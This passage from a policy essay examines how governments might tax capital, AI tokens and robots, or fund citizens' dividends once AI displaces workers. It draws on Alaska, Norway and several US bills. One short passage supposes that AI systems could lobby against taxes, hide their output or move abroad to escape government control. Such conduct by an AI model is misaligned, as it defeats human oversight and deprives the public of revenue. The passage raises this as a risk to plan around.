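Ludwig Straub and Iván Werning corrected this conclusion in a 2020 paper. They showed that even in Judd's own model, the best long-run tax on capital can be well above zero if people are fairly unwilling to move spending from one year to another, so that a lower return doesn't make them save much less. If people are more willing, the best tax does fall to zero, but this may take centuries. In Chamley's model, the best policy may be to keep the tax at the highest permitted rate forever. Economists therefore can't rule out taxing capital on principle.

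Trammell and Patel want a global and highly progressive tax on capital, with higher rates on larger fortunes. They admit that it would do more damage under full automation than it would now. Today, long-run growth comes mainly from better technology, so lower saving makes a country poorer without permanently slowing its growth. If growth came from robots building robots, less saving would mean slower growth for as long as the tax lasted. They would accept slower growth because they see hardly any other way to limit inequality. They also want to spread ownership of capital, since equal incomes would still leave a few people in control of the machines. If concentrated control didn't matter, they argue, the state might as well own all the capital and share out the income.

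Albrecht replies that their assumptions undermine their argument. They expect capital to multiply quickly and move anywhere, which is when owners can most easily escape a tax and leave workers to pay it. An international agreement would stop capital from moving abroad, but people could still save less. And if machines can easily replace workers, firms will cut back on machines more sharply when a tax makes them more expensive.

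His objection is persuasive for the decades in which most people still live on wages, but much weaker for the fully automated economy that Trammell and Patel describe. Owners can pass the tax on to workers only if scarcer machines earn a higher return, and robots that need no workers might earn the same return however many there are. Suppose they earn 20 per cent a year, and owners reinvest 90 per cent of what they keep. A 25 per cent tax slows the growth of their capital from 18 to 13.5 per cent a year. After 50 years, they have only a seventh of the capital they would have had without the tax. But that is still more than 500 times what they started with, and the government has a quarter of the income from it to share among people who would otherwise have nothing.

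This suggests raising taxes on capital as the labour share falls, instead of setting them very high at once. Savers who expected the increases might still save less before they took effect, so a gradual approach would reduce but not eliminate the harm to workers.

### Capital that can leave

A single country might find it hard to keep even a moderate tax on capital. People care much more about where they live than about where their capital is, and Trammell and Patel think this is probably the main reason governments already tax capital income more lightly than wages. They expect automation to make capital even more mobile.

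Owners can move their capital without moving a factory, by building the next one elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. She leaves her existing machines where they are but invests all her profits in the other country. At a return of 5 per cent a year, she will have twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one after about eight years. At 100 per cent, this takes about seven months. Capital also shifts faster when equipment wears out quickly. If her chips lose 30 per cent of their value each year and she replaces them only in the low-tax country, she reaches the same two-to-one ratio in about 14 months, even if her total capital doesn't grow.

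Because automated factories wouldn't need local workers, owners could also build them in almost empty countries. Trammell and Patel add that new technology might let owners put productive capital in international waters or outer space, where no government has jurisdiction.

Governments can sometimes force a tax haven to cooperate. A 2010 American law threatened foreign banks with a 30 per cent tax on payments from the United States if they didn't report their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its tradition of bank secrecy. The threat worked because Switzerland depended on America more than the other way round. Under full automation, a haven could outgrow the countries trying to punish it. If it started with 1 per cent of the world's capital and grew by 40 per cent a year while everyone else grew by 20 per cent, it would have half of the total after about 30 years.

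More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15 per cent on the profits of large multinational companies, so international tax agreements are possible. But in January 2026, after pressure from the US government, the participating countries exempted US-based companies from the tax's main provisions. Trammell and Patel have a "tenuous hope" that AI will help governments detect cheating and make credible promises to punish it.

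Countries that own little of the AI economy would have to tax its profits before they left the country, and the owners could respond by building elsewhere. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, point out that profits going to foreigners have the same effect on inequality within a country as profits going to autonomous AI systems.

A government can instead tax its residents on everything they own, wherever it is. An owner would then owe the same tax whether her robots were in Texas or Malawi, and she could escape it only by moving herself. Wealth taxes usually work this way, and in 2026 some of California's richest residents showed that they would readily move.

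### Taxes on large fortunes

A wealth tax takes a percentage of what someone owns, whether or not it produced any income that year. It can therefore tax billionaires who grow much richer without selling their shares, while most income taxes apply to those gains only when they sell. But a fixed rate takes a smaller share of the income from capital as returns rise. A 2 per cent wealth tax takes 40 per cent of the income from capital that earns 5 per cent a year, but only 10 per cent of the income from capital that earns 20 per cent.

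In 2024 the French economist Gabriel Zucman proposed to the G20 group of large economies that billionaires pay at least 2 per cent of their wealth in tax each year. Under this minimum tax, someone with $10 billion who paid $30 million in income tax would owe another $170 million, while someone with the same wealth who already paid $200 million would owe nothing more. Campaigners in France took up a version that would apply to fortunes of €100 million or more, but the National Assembly voted it down in October 2025.

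California came closer to taxing billionaires' wealth. Proposition 40, on the November 2026 ballot, would have imposed a one-time tax of 5 per cent on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion. Supporters expected it to raise $100 billion over five years, mostly for health care, according to CBS News' *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire wealth tax*. But 52 per cent of voters rejected it, according to *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*, an Associated Press report published by WFTV. Voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans new state taxes on people's financial assets. Lawmakers can't override the ban, so only another popular vote could lift it.

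The tax would have applied to anyone who lived in California on January 1, 2026. Google co-founder Sergey Brin moved to Nevada shortly before that date. According to a Stanford study cited by CBS News, departing billionaires had taken about $540 billion with them, or 30 per cent of the state's billionaire wealth, and the tax might raise only $30 billion. The departures alone would have reduced the expected revenue from $100 billion to about $70 billion, so the lower estimate must also depend on other assumptions. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Joseph Stiglitz supported the tax and said that California had attracted more venture funding since the campaign for it began. Venture funding could have grown even as billionaires left, because a billionaire can move to Nevada and keep investing in San Francisco.

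Opponents of the tax raised more than $333 million and outspent its supporters ten to one. Brin alone gave $102 million, according to Ynetnews' *The ‘Avengers’ won*. If he had stayed in California, a 5 per cent tax on his estimated $260 billion would have cost him about $13 billion. The campaign is an example of how rich people can use politics to protect their wealth, although their spending may not have decided the result. Governor Gavin Newsom and the state's main teachers' association also opposed the tax, and taxes on high incomes did better in the same election. WFTV reports that Washington's voters kept a 9.9 per cent tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado's approved an 8.4 per cent rate on income above the same level. Voters may be more willing to tax high incomes than large fortunes, or opponents of the income taxes may have spent less.

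Wealth taxes are also hard to collect from people whose fortunes are in private companies. Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, has much of his wealth in Stripe shares, which he can't quickly sell on a stock exchange. A government could solve this by accepting shares as payment. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed something similar in 2026 with a one-time 50 per cent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in those companies.

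### Taxes on spending

A consumption tax, such as a sales tax or the value-added tax (VAT) common in Europe, is charged when people spend, so moving capital abroad doesn't help them avoid it. Korinek and Lockwood conclude that consumption taxes may become governments' main source of revenue once AI displaces labour. They also see more reason to tax some goods more heavily than others. Economists usually advise against this, partly because an income tax can redistribute money with less distortion, but a tax on wages loses its usefulness when there are few wages to tax.

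Even a flat tax on spending would benefit the poor if the government returned the revenue in equal payments. Suppose one family spends $100,000 a year and another spends $10,000. A 25 per cent tax collects $27,500, and each family gets back $13,750. The poorer family gains $11,250, and the richer one loses the same amount. Trammell and Patel accept that, in their automated economy, such a tax would not discourage saving, because it would fall equally on spending now and spending later.

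A consumption tax would do much less to prevent a small group from owning everything. The two families each started with $100,000 of capital, but in the first year the more frugal one spent $2,000 and the other spent $10,000. The second family would pay five times as much tax, though both were equally rich. The frugal family would pay more later, once it spent more, but it could keep accumulating companies in the meantime. Buying a newspaper company counts as an investment, so a billionaire could acquire a great deal of influence without paying any consumption tax. Rich people could also delay their spending if they expected a future government to cut the tax.

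For this reason, Trammell and Patel suggest requiring rich people to spend a minimum share of their wealth, much as American foundations have to spend 5 per cent of their assets each year. This would amount to a 100 per cent tax on saving above a certain limit. It is a crude way to stop fortunes from growing, but might be easier to explain to voters than a complicated tax.

### Inheritance and land

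Trammell and Patel think an inheritance tax would discourage saving less than other taxes on capital, because people tend to care less about their heirs' money than about their own. Research they cite suggests that about half of what people leave behind is money they had meant to spend but didn't live long enough to. They would tax large inheritances and subsidise small ones, perhaps starting with a payment to every newborn child. That would give capital directly to people whose parents had none, which most other taxes on the rich do only if the government spends the revenue that way.

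High returns would make inheritance taxes less effective. Suppose a fortune grows by 18 per cent a year while the economy grows by 15. Over a generation of 30 years, the fortune grows 143-fold and the economy 66-fold. A tax on the heirs would have to take 54 per cent each generation to stop the family's share of the economy from rising. If people lived for centuries, the tax might not be due for a very long time. A family that put its money in a trust might avoid it entirely unless the law taxed trusts as well.

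The traditional argument for taxing land, associated with the American economist Henry George, is that land can't be moved abroad and a tax doesn't reduce its supply. According to a summary on Progress.org, Korinek and Lockwood extend this argument to other things in fixed supply, such as radio spectrum and unique datasets, while leaving the normal return on capital untaxed.

But land and natural resources earn too little. Trammell and Patel put their share of the world's income at no more than 5 per cent. Even if a government took all of it, it would collect only about a fifth of the 24 per cent of national income it needed in the example. If it tried to take more than land could earn, nobody would want to own any. Urban land would add to the total, but much of its value comes from being near other people and businesses, and that value could fall if automated firms could operate anywhere.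 Assessors also struggle to separate the value of a field from the value of its irrigation system. The share of income going to land and natural resources could eventually rise to nearly 100 per cent if solar panels and robot factories filled the world, but that may be a long way off.

### Robot taxes

Economists have usually opposed taxes on particular machines. In 1971 Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that a government with a full range of other taxes should tax what people buy and leave firms free to choose how to make it. If a robot can pack boxes more cheaply than a person, firms should use the robot, and the government can tax the extra income to compensate the packer. The case for a robot tax therefore depends on the government being unable to compensate workers well enough in other ways.

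João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles studied this case in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022). Their model includes older workers who trained for routine jobs and can no longer change occupation. A robot tax helps them by keeping up demand for their work. Young people can still choose other careers, so the best robot tax falls to zero once the older workers retire. Arnaud Costinot and Werning also found a case for a small tax, roughly 1 to 3.7 per cent of a robot's value. They showed that the best tax may fall as automation advances, even if inequality is rising.

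*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds a similar turning point for office work. In its model, taxing AI becomes worthwhile when people in cognitive jobs start to consider switching to manual ones, probably because the tax keeps up pay in cognitive jobs and so encourages people to stay. All three results assume that workers can still move to other jobs. If robots could do every job, retraining wouldn't help, and robots would make up so much of the economy's capital that a robot tax would be close to a general tax on capital.

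To tax robots, governments would have to decide what counts as one, and they would have trouble doing so. A warehouse arm clearly counts, but dishwashers, self-checkout tills and accounting software also replace labour. Firms would choose whichever machines the law left out. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some scholars doubt whether officials could define, administer and justify a robot tax.

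Sanders has been the best-known supporter of a robot tax in Congress. *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), a report by his minority staff on the Senate HELP Committee, called for a "direct excise tax" on AI and automation at large companies, with the money going to affected workers, but gave no rate. The staff asked ChatGPT to assess job descriptions and estimated from the results that nearly 100 million American jobs could disappear within ten years. They acknowledged the limits of this method. Rinehart (2025), writing for the American Enterprise Institute, saw serious problems with both the report and the proposed tax. Sanders then planned a bill, but the Republican senator Lindsey Graham told the Washington Examiner it would be "dead on arrival".

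The same staff report contains an easier reform that would not require anyone to define a robot. American companies can often deduct the cost of a machine from their taxable profits much faster than the machine wears out. The staff estimated that ending this advantage for automation would raise about $1.5 trillion over ten years. But the change would also make ordinary equipment more expensive, including tools that make workers more productive.

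### Taxes on tokens and computing

AI services are easier to measure than robots. Language models process text in small pieces called tokens, and AI companies already count these to bill their largest customers, according to The American Prospect. In August 2026, Representative Greg Casar and two other Democrats introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act. Large AI companies would pay tax on the value of their tokens or their revenue from AI, whichever was greater, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). A company that ran a freely available model itself would pay if it used the model to cut its workforce costs. The money would fund jobs in construction, child care and elder care.

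The bill described in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) would tax tokens at 2 per cent and revenue at 3 per cent while unemployment was at or below 5 per cent, and would raise both rates as unemployment rose. The tax would raise more money when more people needed work, though an ordinary recession would also push up the rates. AI sales of $200 billion a year would yield $6 billion at the starting rate of 3 per cent, or less than $20 for each American.

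Such low rates would hardly slow automation. If AI does a task for $5 that a clerk does for $25, a 3 per cent tax raises the AI's price to $5.15. The clerk could compete only if the tax were at least 400 per cent. At these rates the bill would mainly raise money, though Casar hopes it will also save jobs.

A heavier tax would face a different objection. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) distinguishes AI services that people use themselves from AI that firms use to produce something else. Korinek and Lockwood would tax a household's chatbot subscription but be wary of taxing the computing a laboratory uses to design medicines. If every firm in a supply chain paid a token tax, the tax would also build up in the final price. Yet a tax only on households would leave employers with just as much reason to replace workers. Because the best tax for raising revenue is a poor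 one for slowing automation, and vice versa, a government has to decide which it mainly wants.

Growiec and colleagues expect that once AI can do all essential work, chips and robots will become the scarce inputs and their owners will receive most of the income. A tax on chips and robots would then reach more of that income than a tax on AI software. But they deliberately leave savers' behaviour out of their model, so it can't show how far such a tax would reduce investment.

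Other American politicians have proposed related taxes. Senator Ron Wyden wants a new excise tax linked to data centres, and Senator Elizabeth Warren would tax AI companies partly on the energy their data centres use. In October 2026, the Russian technology site iXBT (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego was proposing a 10 per cent tax on data centres' revenue, a robot tax and possibly a token tax, to pay for public works. All of these were still proposals in December 2026. Casar's bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and its supporters would then have to reintroduce it.

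Some people in the industry are open to new taxes. Osmonbekov reports that Bill Gates wants to tax tokens and robots because the present system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines". In October 2025, Anthropic published a list of policy ideas that included taxes on tokens or computing, VAT and, if AI caused greater disruption, low taxes on business wealth. It offered them as subjects for research, without endorsing them. OpenAI's April 2026 paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* suggested relying more on taxes on capital gains and company profits and exploring taxes on automated labour. Neither company answered Osmonbekov's questions about whether it supported the taxes before Congress. Korinek sits unpaid on Anthropic's economic advisory council, though according to the note on his paper with Lockwood, the company had no input into it.

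### Taxing AI systems themselves

A consumption tax would also fail if people eventually did little of the spending. Korinek and Lockwood consider a later stage, in which AI systems produce most of the economy's value and use most of it to expand. They treat taxing these systems like harvesting a forest, where cutting too much now leaves less to cut later.

Suppose the AI systems' resources would grow by 20 per cent a year if they were untaxed. A yearly tax of 5 per cent of the resources would reduce that growth to 15 per cent, and a tax of 15 per cent would reduce it to 5 per cent. The higher tax raises three times as much at first, but after about 12 years the lower tax raises more each year. The best rate therefore depends on how much people care about future revenue compared with what they need now.

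This tax could provide the return flow that Millidge's argument leaves out, and keep humanity's share of the economy from falling to zero. But AI systems, unlike a forest, could lobby against the tax, hide what they produce or move abroad. A government could collect the tax only if it could still make AI systems pay, so it would have to establish the tax before people lost control.

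## Public wealth funds and citizens' dividends

A public wealth fund would give the public part ownership of AI companies. The government holds shares and other assets on everyone's behalf and spends part of the return on public services or on equal payments to citizens, called citizens' dividends. If AI moved income from workers to owners, the dividend would tend to rise as wages fell. A tax on AI companies could also raise money for the public, but voters can repeal it at any election, and the companies can move their profits abroad.

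Most existing funds grew out of oil or minerals that the state already owned. States don't own AI in the same way, so an AI fund would have to get its assets differently. A government could tax companies in shares instead of cash, or ask for shares in return for subsidies and goodwill. It could also buy shares, but this redistributes little because the sellers receive the full price. If the US government borrowed $1 trillion at 4 per cent and bought shares that earned 7 per cent, it would gain $30 billion a year. That is about $88 for each of 340 million Americans, who would bear the loss if the shares fell.

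A fund's managers normally vote its shares, so a fund can spread the income from AI widely while leaving control of AI with a few people. Most funds limit yearly payouts to between 3 and 5 per cent of their value. A fund that earns 7 per cent a year while prices rise by 2 per cent can pay out about 5 per cent a year forever without losing purchasing power.

### Norway and Alaska

Norway's oil fund, officially the Government Pension Fund Global, is worth about $2 trillion. A branch of the central bank invests it entirely outside Norway, and the fund owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares. The government may spend roughly 3 per cent of the fund each year, the return it expects after inflation. This money covers about a quarter of the state budget, and citizens receive no direct payments from the fund.

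Alaska's Permanent Fund is much smaller, at more than $80 billion, but it has paid almost every resident an equal dividend each year since 1982. Alaskans voted in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into it. Under the state constitution, the legislature cannot spend the principal, but it can spend the earnings by an ordinary vote.

In 2016, when low oil prices had left Alaska with a large deficit, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the state's dividend. Each resident received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. A state senator and two former legislators sued, but in 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the dividend needs a new appropriation every year, like any other spending, and that the governor can veto it. An Alaskan can't sell her share of the fund or sue for her payment, so the dividend is closer to a state benefit than to property.

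A 2018 law limits the legislature's annual withdrawals to about 5 per cent of the fund's average value over five years, but legislators still decide how much of that becomes dividends. The payment was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025, although the fund had not shrunk. Five per cent of $80 billion is about $5,400 per resident, so less than a fifth of the permitted amount now reaches people as cash. Most of the rest pays for state services. Alaska has no income tax, and a cut to the dividend takes the same amount from every recipient, whatever their income.

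### Proposals for an AI fund

Sam Altman proposed an American Equity Fund in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Each year, large companies would pay a tax of 2.5 per cent of their market value in shares, and landowners would pay 2.5 per cent of the value of their land in cash. Every adult would receive money and shares. Altman assumed that American companies and land, then worth about $80 trillion, would double in value within ten years, and estimated that each of 250 million adults would receive $13,500 a year. After about 27 years of the share tax, a company's original owners would hold half of it unless they bought shares back.

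OpenAI's 2026 proposal is vaguer. It describes a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and in firms that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens, according to the passage reproduced in Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. OpenAI left governments and AI companies to work out where the first assets would come from. On the web page introducing the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

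According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026), Altman and other executives later proposed that each leading American AI developer give 5 per cent of its shares to a fund like Alaska's. It was unclear whether any other developer would agree. OpenAI was then worth $852 billion, so its contribution would have been about $43 billion. At a 4 per cent payout, that would give each American $5 a year.

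Anthropic treats a public wealth fund as an emergency measure. According to Fortune (2026), its June 2026 policy framework sets out responses to unemployment of 5 per cent, 10 per cent and an unspecified "unprecedented" level. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic mentions basic income, sovereign wealth models and equity sharing only for the third level, where it says it is less certain about the right answers.

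Sanders would go much further. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in June 2026, would make every company with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue issue new shares to the government until it held half of the company's shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, so the existing owners would keep their shares but own only half the company. Whenever the company later gave an employee a share, it would have to give the government one too. Companies with other lines of business would have to separate their AI business first.

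A seven-member commission would vote the shares and choose as many directors as the shares entitle it to. The president would appoint the commissioners from lists from the leaders of the two houses of Congress, with no more than four from one party. The commissioners would have to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, and their directors could put these goals ahead of profit. With half the votes, the commission could block any proposal that needs a majority, but it would need the support of at least one other shareholder to pass its own.

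The bill lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk as supporters of an AI wealth fund, which overstates their support. Anthropic had included such funds in an earlier list of policy ideas without endorsing them. In the passage the bill quotes, Musk talks about government cheques and doesn't mention a fund.

Schena (2026) reports a June survey in which about seven in ten Americans thought the government should require AI companies to hand over half their stock. But TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* gave the bill virtually no chance of passing, and it will lapse in January 2027 along with Casar's token tax. Democrats will control the next Congress, though Donald Trump will still be president. Even if a similar bill became law, companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and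 Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

### The stakes the US government already owns

Trump's administration has acquired shares without a public wealth fund. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* lists 43 deals for shares or rights to shares, costing around $30 billion. The largest is a roughly 10 per cent stake in the chipmaker Intel. The government paid $8.9 billion for it, including $5.7 billion in grants already awarded to Intel but not yet paid, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA*. The stake was worth $61 billion at its peak and about $41 billion after Intel's shares fell.

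Trump said in November 2026 that he would have loved a stake in the chip designer Nvidia too but did not want to be sued. He had already called for an American sovereign wealth fund in an executive order of February 2025 (discussed by American Action Forum). Yet the government's existing stakes pay citizens nothing, and nobody is in overall charge of them. Trump's officials disagree about what to do with any shares the government gets in AI companies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick prefers a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would put the shares into accounts for individual children.

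### How much a fund could pay

Paying 340 million people $12,000 a year would cost $4.08 trillion annually. A fund that paid out 4 per cent of its value each year would need $102 trillion to cover this. All the companies listed on American stock exchanges were worth roughly $70 trillion at the start of 2026, so even a government that owned every share could pay each person only about $8,200 a year.

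In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders's office estimates half the value of AI companies alone at $7 trillion, which implies a total of about $14 trillion.

| What the public owns | Value of the fund | Yearly payment per person at 4% | Growth in company values needed to pay $12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the AI companies | $0.7 trillion | $82 | 146-fold |
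| 50% of the AI companies | $7 trillion | $824 | 15-fold |
| 5% of all listed companies | $3.5 trillion | $412 | 29-fold |
| 50% of all listed companies | $35 trillion | $4,118 | 3-fold |

The payments rise in proportion to company values. A 5 per cent stake in the whole market would pay $471 per person instead of $412 if the market were worth $80 trillion instead of $70 trillion. A half share of the AI companies would pay $12,000 per person after about 40 years of growth at 7 per cent a year, or about 15 years at 20 per cent. The payments would be too small to live on today, but they might be large enough in an economy where people needed them. If AI disappoints, the payments stay low, but people still have their wages.

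This insurance could fail if AI replaced workers but competition kept AI companies' profits low. The gains would then go to the AI companies' customers or to the owners of scarce land and energy. A fund that held a broad mix of assets would receive some of those gains, which is a good reason to include firms that use AI, as OpenAI suggests.

Sanders promises each American more than $1,000 in the first year, based on a 5 per cent payout. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), he told reporters that the money would come from the companies' own dividends but acknowledged that many AI firms make no profit. If the companies paid dividends of 1 per cent of their value, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $206 per person.

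The fund could sell shares to make up the difference, though Sanders doesn't want it to. The LPE Project, a group of left-leaning legal scholars, thinks the public stake would be so large that the fund could sell shares regularly without losing influence over the companies. That is true for a while, but if the fund sold a twentieth of its holding each year, its 50 per cent stake would fall to 30 per cent in ten years.

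Share prices can also fall. Prospect warns that the state might end up with part of "wildly expensive businesses that are spending billions to collect millions". A payout rule can soften the effect of a crash on payments by using an average of the fund's past values. If the fund's value halved and stayed there, the payment under a five-year average like Alaska's would fall by about 10 per cent of its original level each year for five years. Sanders's bill averages over only twelve months, so the full cut would arrive within about a year.

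### Companies that escape

Much of the growth from AI may come from private companies, but Norway's fund generally can't invest in a company until it is about to list on a stock exchange. A fund with wider powers could buy shares earlier. Trammell and Patel remark that the sultan of Oman can invest directly in Musk's company xAI. A national fund rich enough to do the same would give people with no savings a share in such companies.

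Sanders's tax would apply directly to private companies, with the Treasury estimating their value. But a company whose AI revenue rose from $199 million to $201 million would cross the threshold and go from owing nothing to owing half the company. Expecting this, investors would pay less for shares in young companies, or founders might start their companies abroad. The bill includes rules against moving offshore to escape the tax, but these would do little about rivals that had always been based in China. Altman's rate of 2.5 per cent a year would give companies less reason to stay below the threshold, although it could also drive founders abroad.

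Neither fund would pay anything to people outside the country that owns the companies. If Sanders's fund divided its first payout among everyone in the world, each person would get about $43. A government without AI companies could buy foreign shares, as Norway does, but it would need a source of money like Norway's oil revenue.

### Protecting the fund from politicians

Alaska's experience suggests that the fund is easier to protect than the payment. No governor has spent the principal, because that would require a constitutional amendment, but legislators have cut the dividend repeatedly. The cuts were unpopular, and Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising full dividends, but he couldn't get the legislature to pay them every year. Sanders's bill has the same weakness, because Congress would have to approve the payments and could spend the money on housing or health care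 instead.

Lawmakers could write the dividend into the constitution or give each citizen a legal right to a fixed part of the payout. They could also put shares into accounts that people own individually. A legal right would make citizens more like owners and less like people on benefits, but it would stop a government from using the money in an emergency, and it would protect citizens only while courts could enforce it. Alaskan politicians cut their state's dividend even though they needed their constituents' votes and work, and a government that needed neither could cut a dividend more easily.

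An independent manager can resist attempts to spend the principal, and Norway's central bank has done this well for three decades. Independence is more valuable and harder to maintain when the manager also controls companies. A party that held the presidency and both houses of Congress could fill four of the seven seats on Sanders's commission, and so direct half the votes in every large AI company. The president could remove commissioners only for misconduct or neglect, but the Supreme Court has weakened such protections since 2020. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected that nationalising AI would speed up a "corporate-government fusion", according to Fortune (2026). He had his own reasons to oppose the bill, but anyone worried about an AI-enabled coup should take his objection seriously.

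### A regulator that profits from AI

If a proposed safety rule would lower the value of AI companies by 10 per cent, a $7 trillion fund invested in them that pays out 5 per cent a year would pay out $35 billion less annually, or about $103 less per citizen. Voters would have a personal reason to oppose the rule, and a government short of money would have an even stronger one. In *Debatable* (Chalfant, 2026), Senator Angus King called this a "built-in conflict of interest", and Senator Tim Kaine worried that the Pentagon would favour companies in which it owned shares when it awarded contracts.

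A government that owns shares in a company might also rescue it when it ought to fail. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake* expects critics to raise this objection to Altman's offer. Sanders's bill forbids using the fund's money for bailouts, but Congress could still pay for one from other sources.

*Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Schneier on Security, 2026), by the security expert Bruce Schneier and a co-writer, argues that public ownership gives companies more influence over the government. Norway's fund owns large stakes in oil companies, and they think the government's dependence on those companies has held back its climate policy. They would rather tax AI and regulate it separately. Some recent evidence supports their argument. In November 2025, Norway's parliament suspended the fund's ethical exclusions after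 ministers warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in large American technology companies.

Taxing AI companies creates much of the same conflict of interest as owning shares in them. Norway takes 78 per cent of oil companies' profits in tax, so it would depend on oil even if its fund owned no oil shares. A government that takes a quarter of AI profits in tax has nearly the same financial interest in them as one that owns a quarter of the companies. But Norway has taxed carbon emissions from its offshore oil industry since 1991, so a financial interest does not rule out regulation.

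Spreading the fund's money more widely reduces the conflict better than replacing shares with taxes does. If AI companies made up a fifth of the fund, the same safety rule would lower its value by 2 per cent, and perhaps less if some of the lost profits went to other companies it owned. Norway's fund is not allowed to hold more than 10 per cent of any company's voting shares, so it rarely has much to gain from protecting one. But a fund like that has little power to stop a company from doing something dangerous, and giving the public that power is half the purpose of Sanders's bill. If the public holds more shares to get more control, it also loses more money when it uses that control to slow AI down.

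### Dividends or a basic income?

A basic income is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone, which governments usually propose to finance from taxes. It could start much sooner than a dividend of the same size, because it wouldn't require building a $102 trillion fund first. But it would need about $4 trillion in revenue every year, roughly three quarters of what the federal government now collects. It would also be harder to restore if politicians cut it. Alaska could restore its full dividend next year because its fund still exists, whereas a country that repealed a tax on AI would have to win political support for the tax again.

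Neither kind of payment seems to make many people stop working. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), by Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu, compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had matched its employment before the dividend began. They found no effect on overall employment, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points.

A large trial in Texas and Illinois, which Altman helped to fund, tested bigger payments. One thousand people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, while a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024 that the larger payment made people 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force and reduced their work by about 1.3 hours a week. Excluding the payments, their income was about $1,500 a year lower than the comparison group's.

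The difference from Alaska could come from the size of the payment or from who received it. Jones and Marinescu think Alaskans spent their dividends locally, which created work for other Alaskans and offset any desire to work less. A thousand recipients scattered across two states could not have had that effect. Alaska's result is also a poor guide to a fully automated economy, where the extra spending would mostly create work for machines. By then, though, few people would worry about whether a payment discouraged work.

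What recipients do with the money would matter more. In the Texas and Illinois trial, recipients got $36,000 each over three years. The payments raised household spending by about $300 a month but had almost no effect on people's wealth, because their debts grew along with their savings. The average recipient did not become an owner of capital. A permanent payment might have a different effect, since these payments were temporary and went to people with many urgent needs.

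## Rules on who may own AI and its profits

People who receive payments depend on whoever sets the amount, while people who own shares have a legal claim and usually a vote. In the United States, Congress can cut a benefit with an ordinary law. The Supreme Court ruled in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960) that workers have no property right to their Social Security pensions, even after years of contributions. But if the government takes people's shares, the Constitution requires it to compensate them.

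British experience suggests that accounts are also harder to cancel. A Labour government gave every child born from September 2002 a small investment account called a Child Trust Fund. The next government ended the scheme for children born after January 2, 2011, but the roughly six million children who already had accounts kept them. But in 2008 Argentina's government took over the private pension accounts of millions of workers and moved their savings into the state system.

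A shareholder's vote is usually worth less than their legal claim. People who own shares through an index fund mostly leave the voting to its managers, and founders can keep shares with extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 per cent of Meta but controls about 60 per cent of its votes.

Spreading ownership would also slow growth somewhat. Trammell and Patel point out that concentrated ownership is efficient because large investors can earn higher returns. People would hand their savings to a few big investors in exchange for a share of the profits if doing so were easy enough. A government that wanted most people to own capital directly would have to resist this tendency.

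### Accounts from birth

Under a 2025 law, the US Treasury puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. These accounts, called Trump Accounts, hold low-fee funds of mostly American shares, and the child generally can't withdraw anything before the year she turns 18. Her family can add up to $5,000 a year.

The accounts make every eligible child an owner, but they most help children whose parents can already afford to save. At a return of 7 per cent, $1,000 grows to about $3,400 in 18 years, enough to pay out $135 a year at 4 per cent. A child whose parents add the full $5,000 every year will have about $173,000, or 51 times as much.

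Baby bonds, an idea developed by the economists Darrick Hamilton and William Darity, give more to poorer children. Senator Cory Booker has proposed $1,000 at birth and up to $2,000 a year afterwards, depending on the family's income. At the same 7 per cent return, the poorest children would have about $71,000 at 18. Connecticut already invests $3,200 for each baby whose birth is covered by its Medicaid programme, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.

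All these accounts take years to pay out. A child born in 2026 can't withdraw her money until 2044, and her parents get nothing. If wages collapsed in 2035, the family would need the money nine years before then.

### Shares in private companies

OpenAI's reported value rose from about $29 billion in early 2023 to $852 billion in March 2026. Index funds missed nearly all of this growth, except through their shares in companies such as Microsoft. American law mostly limits private share offerings to people who earn more than $200,000 a year or have a net worth above $1 million, excluding their home.

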